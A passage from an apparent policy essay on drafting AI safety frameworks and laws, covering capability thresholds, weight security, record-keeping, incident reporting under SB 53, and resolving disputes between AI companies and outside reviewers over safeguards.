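| Inconclusive tests | Rule that the stronger safeguards apply | The test results and the safeguards in use |
| Capability thresholds | Presumptive number with an expiry date | Test results and reasons for any exception |
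| Security of model weights | List of minimum controls, plus a duty to resist named kinds of attacker | The controls, then a specialist's opinion |
| Whether safeguards are adequate | Stated objective, written reasons and an outside reviewer | The reasons and the reviewer's opinion |
| Relaxing safeguards because of a rival | Judgment, with public notice beforehand | The notice and the evidence about the rival |

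The clause about who decides is probably the easiest to improve. Google DeepMind could quickly replace "appropriate governance function" with a job title. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, for example, a written statement of responsibilities stops managers from blaming a committee, although regulators still have to judge whether the managers took reasonable steps.

Records matter most when assessing compliance requires judgment, as the FSA's auditors found when they tried to reconstruct decisions about Northern Rock. If a framework required a company to record and date its reasons for every major decision, people would still argue about whether the safeguards were adequate, but they would know what the company had considered.

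The definition of an incident should be broad enough to include attacks like the one on Hugging Face. If SB 53 also covered any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, OpenAI would have had to report that attack within 15 days.

Lawmakers also have to decide which requirements to put in the statute itself. Deadlines and record-keeping requirements can go there because they will rarely need changing. Capability thresholds belong in a document that a regulator can revise within months, because a number that depends on a test like METR's could be useless before the next legislative session.

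The hardest clause to draft is the one that settles disagreements between the company and the reviewer about safeguards. At OpenAI, leadership and the board make the final decision. California's recommended emergency shutdowns and Anthropic's proposed court orders do not cover the more ordinary case in which a reviewer thinks the safeguards are somewhat too weak and the company wants to release the model anyway.
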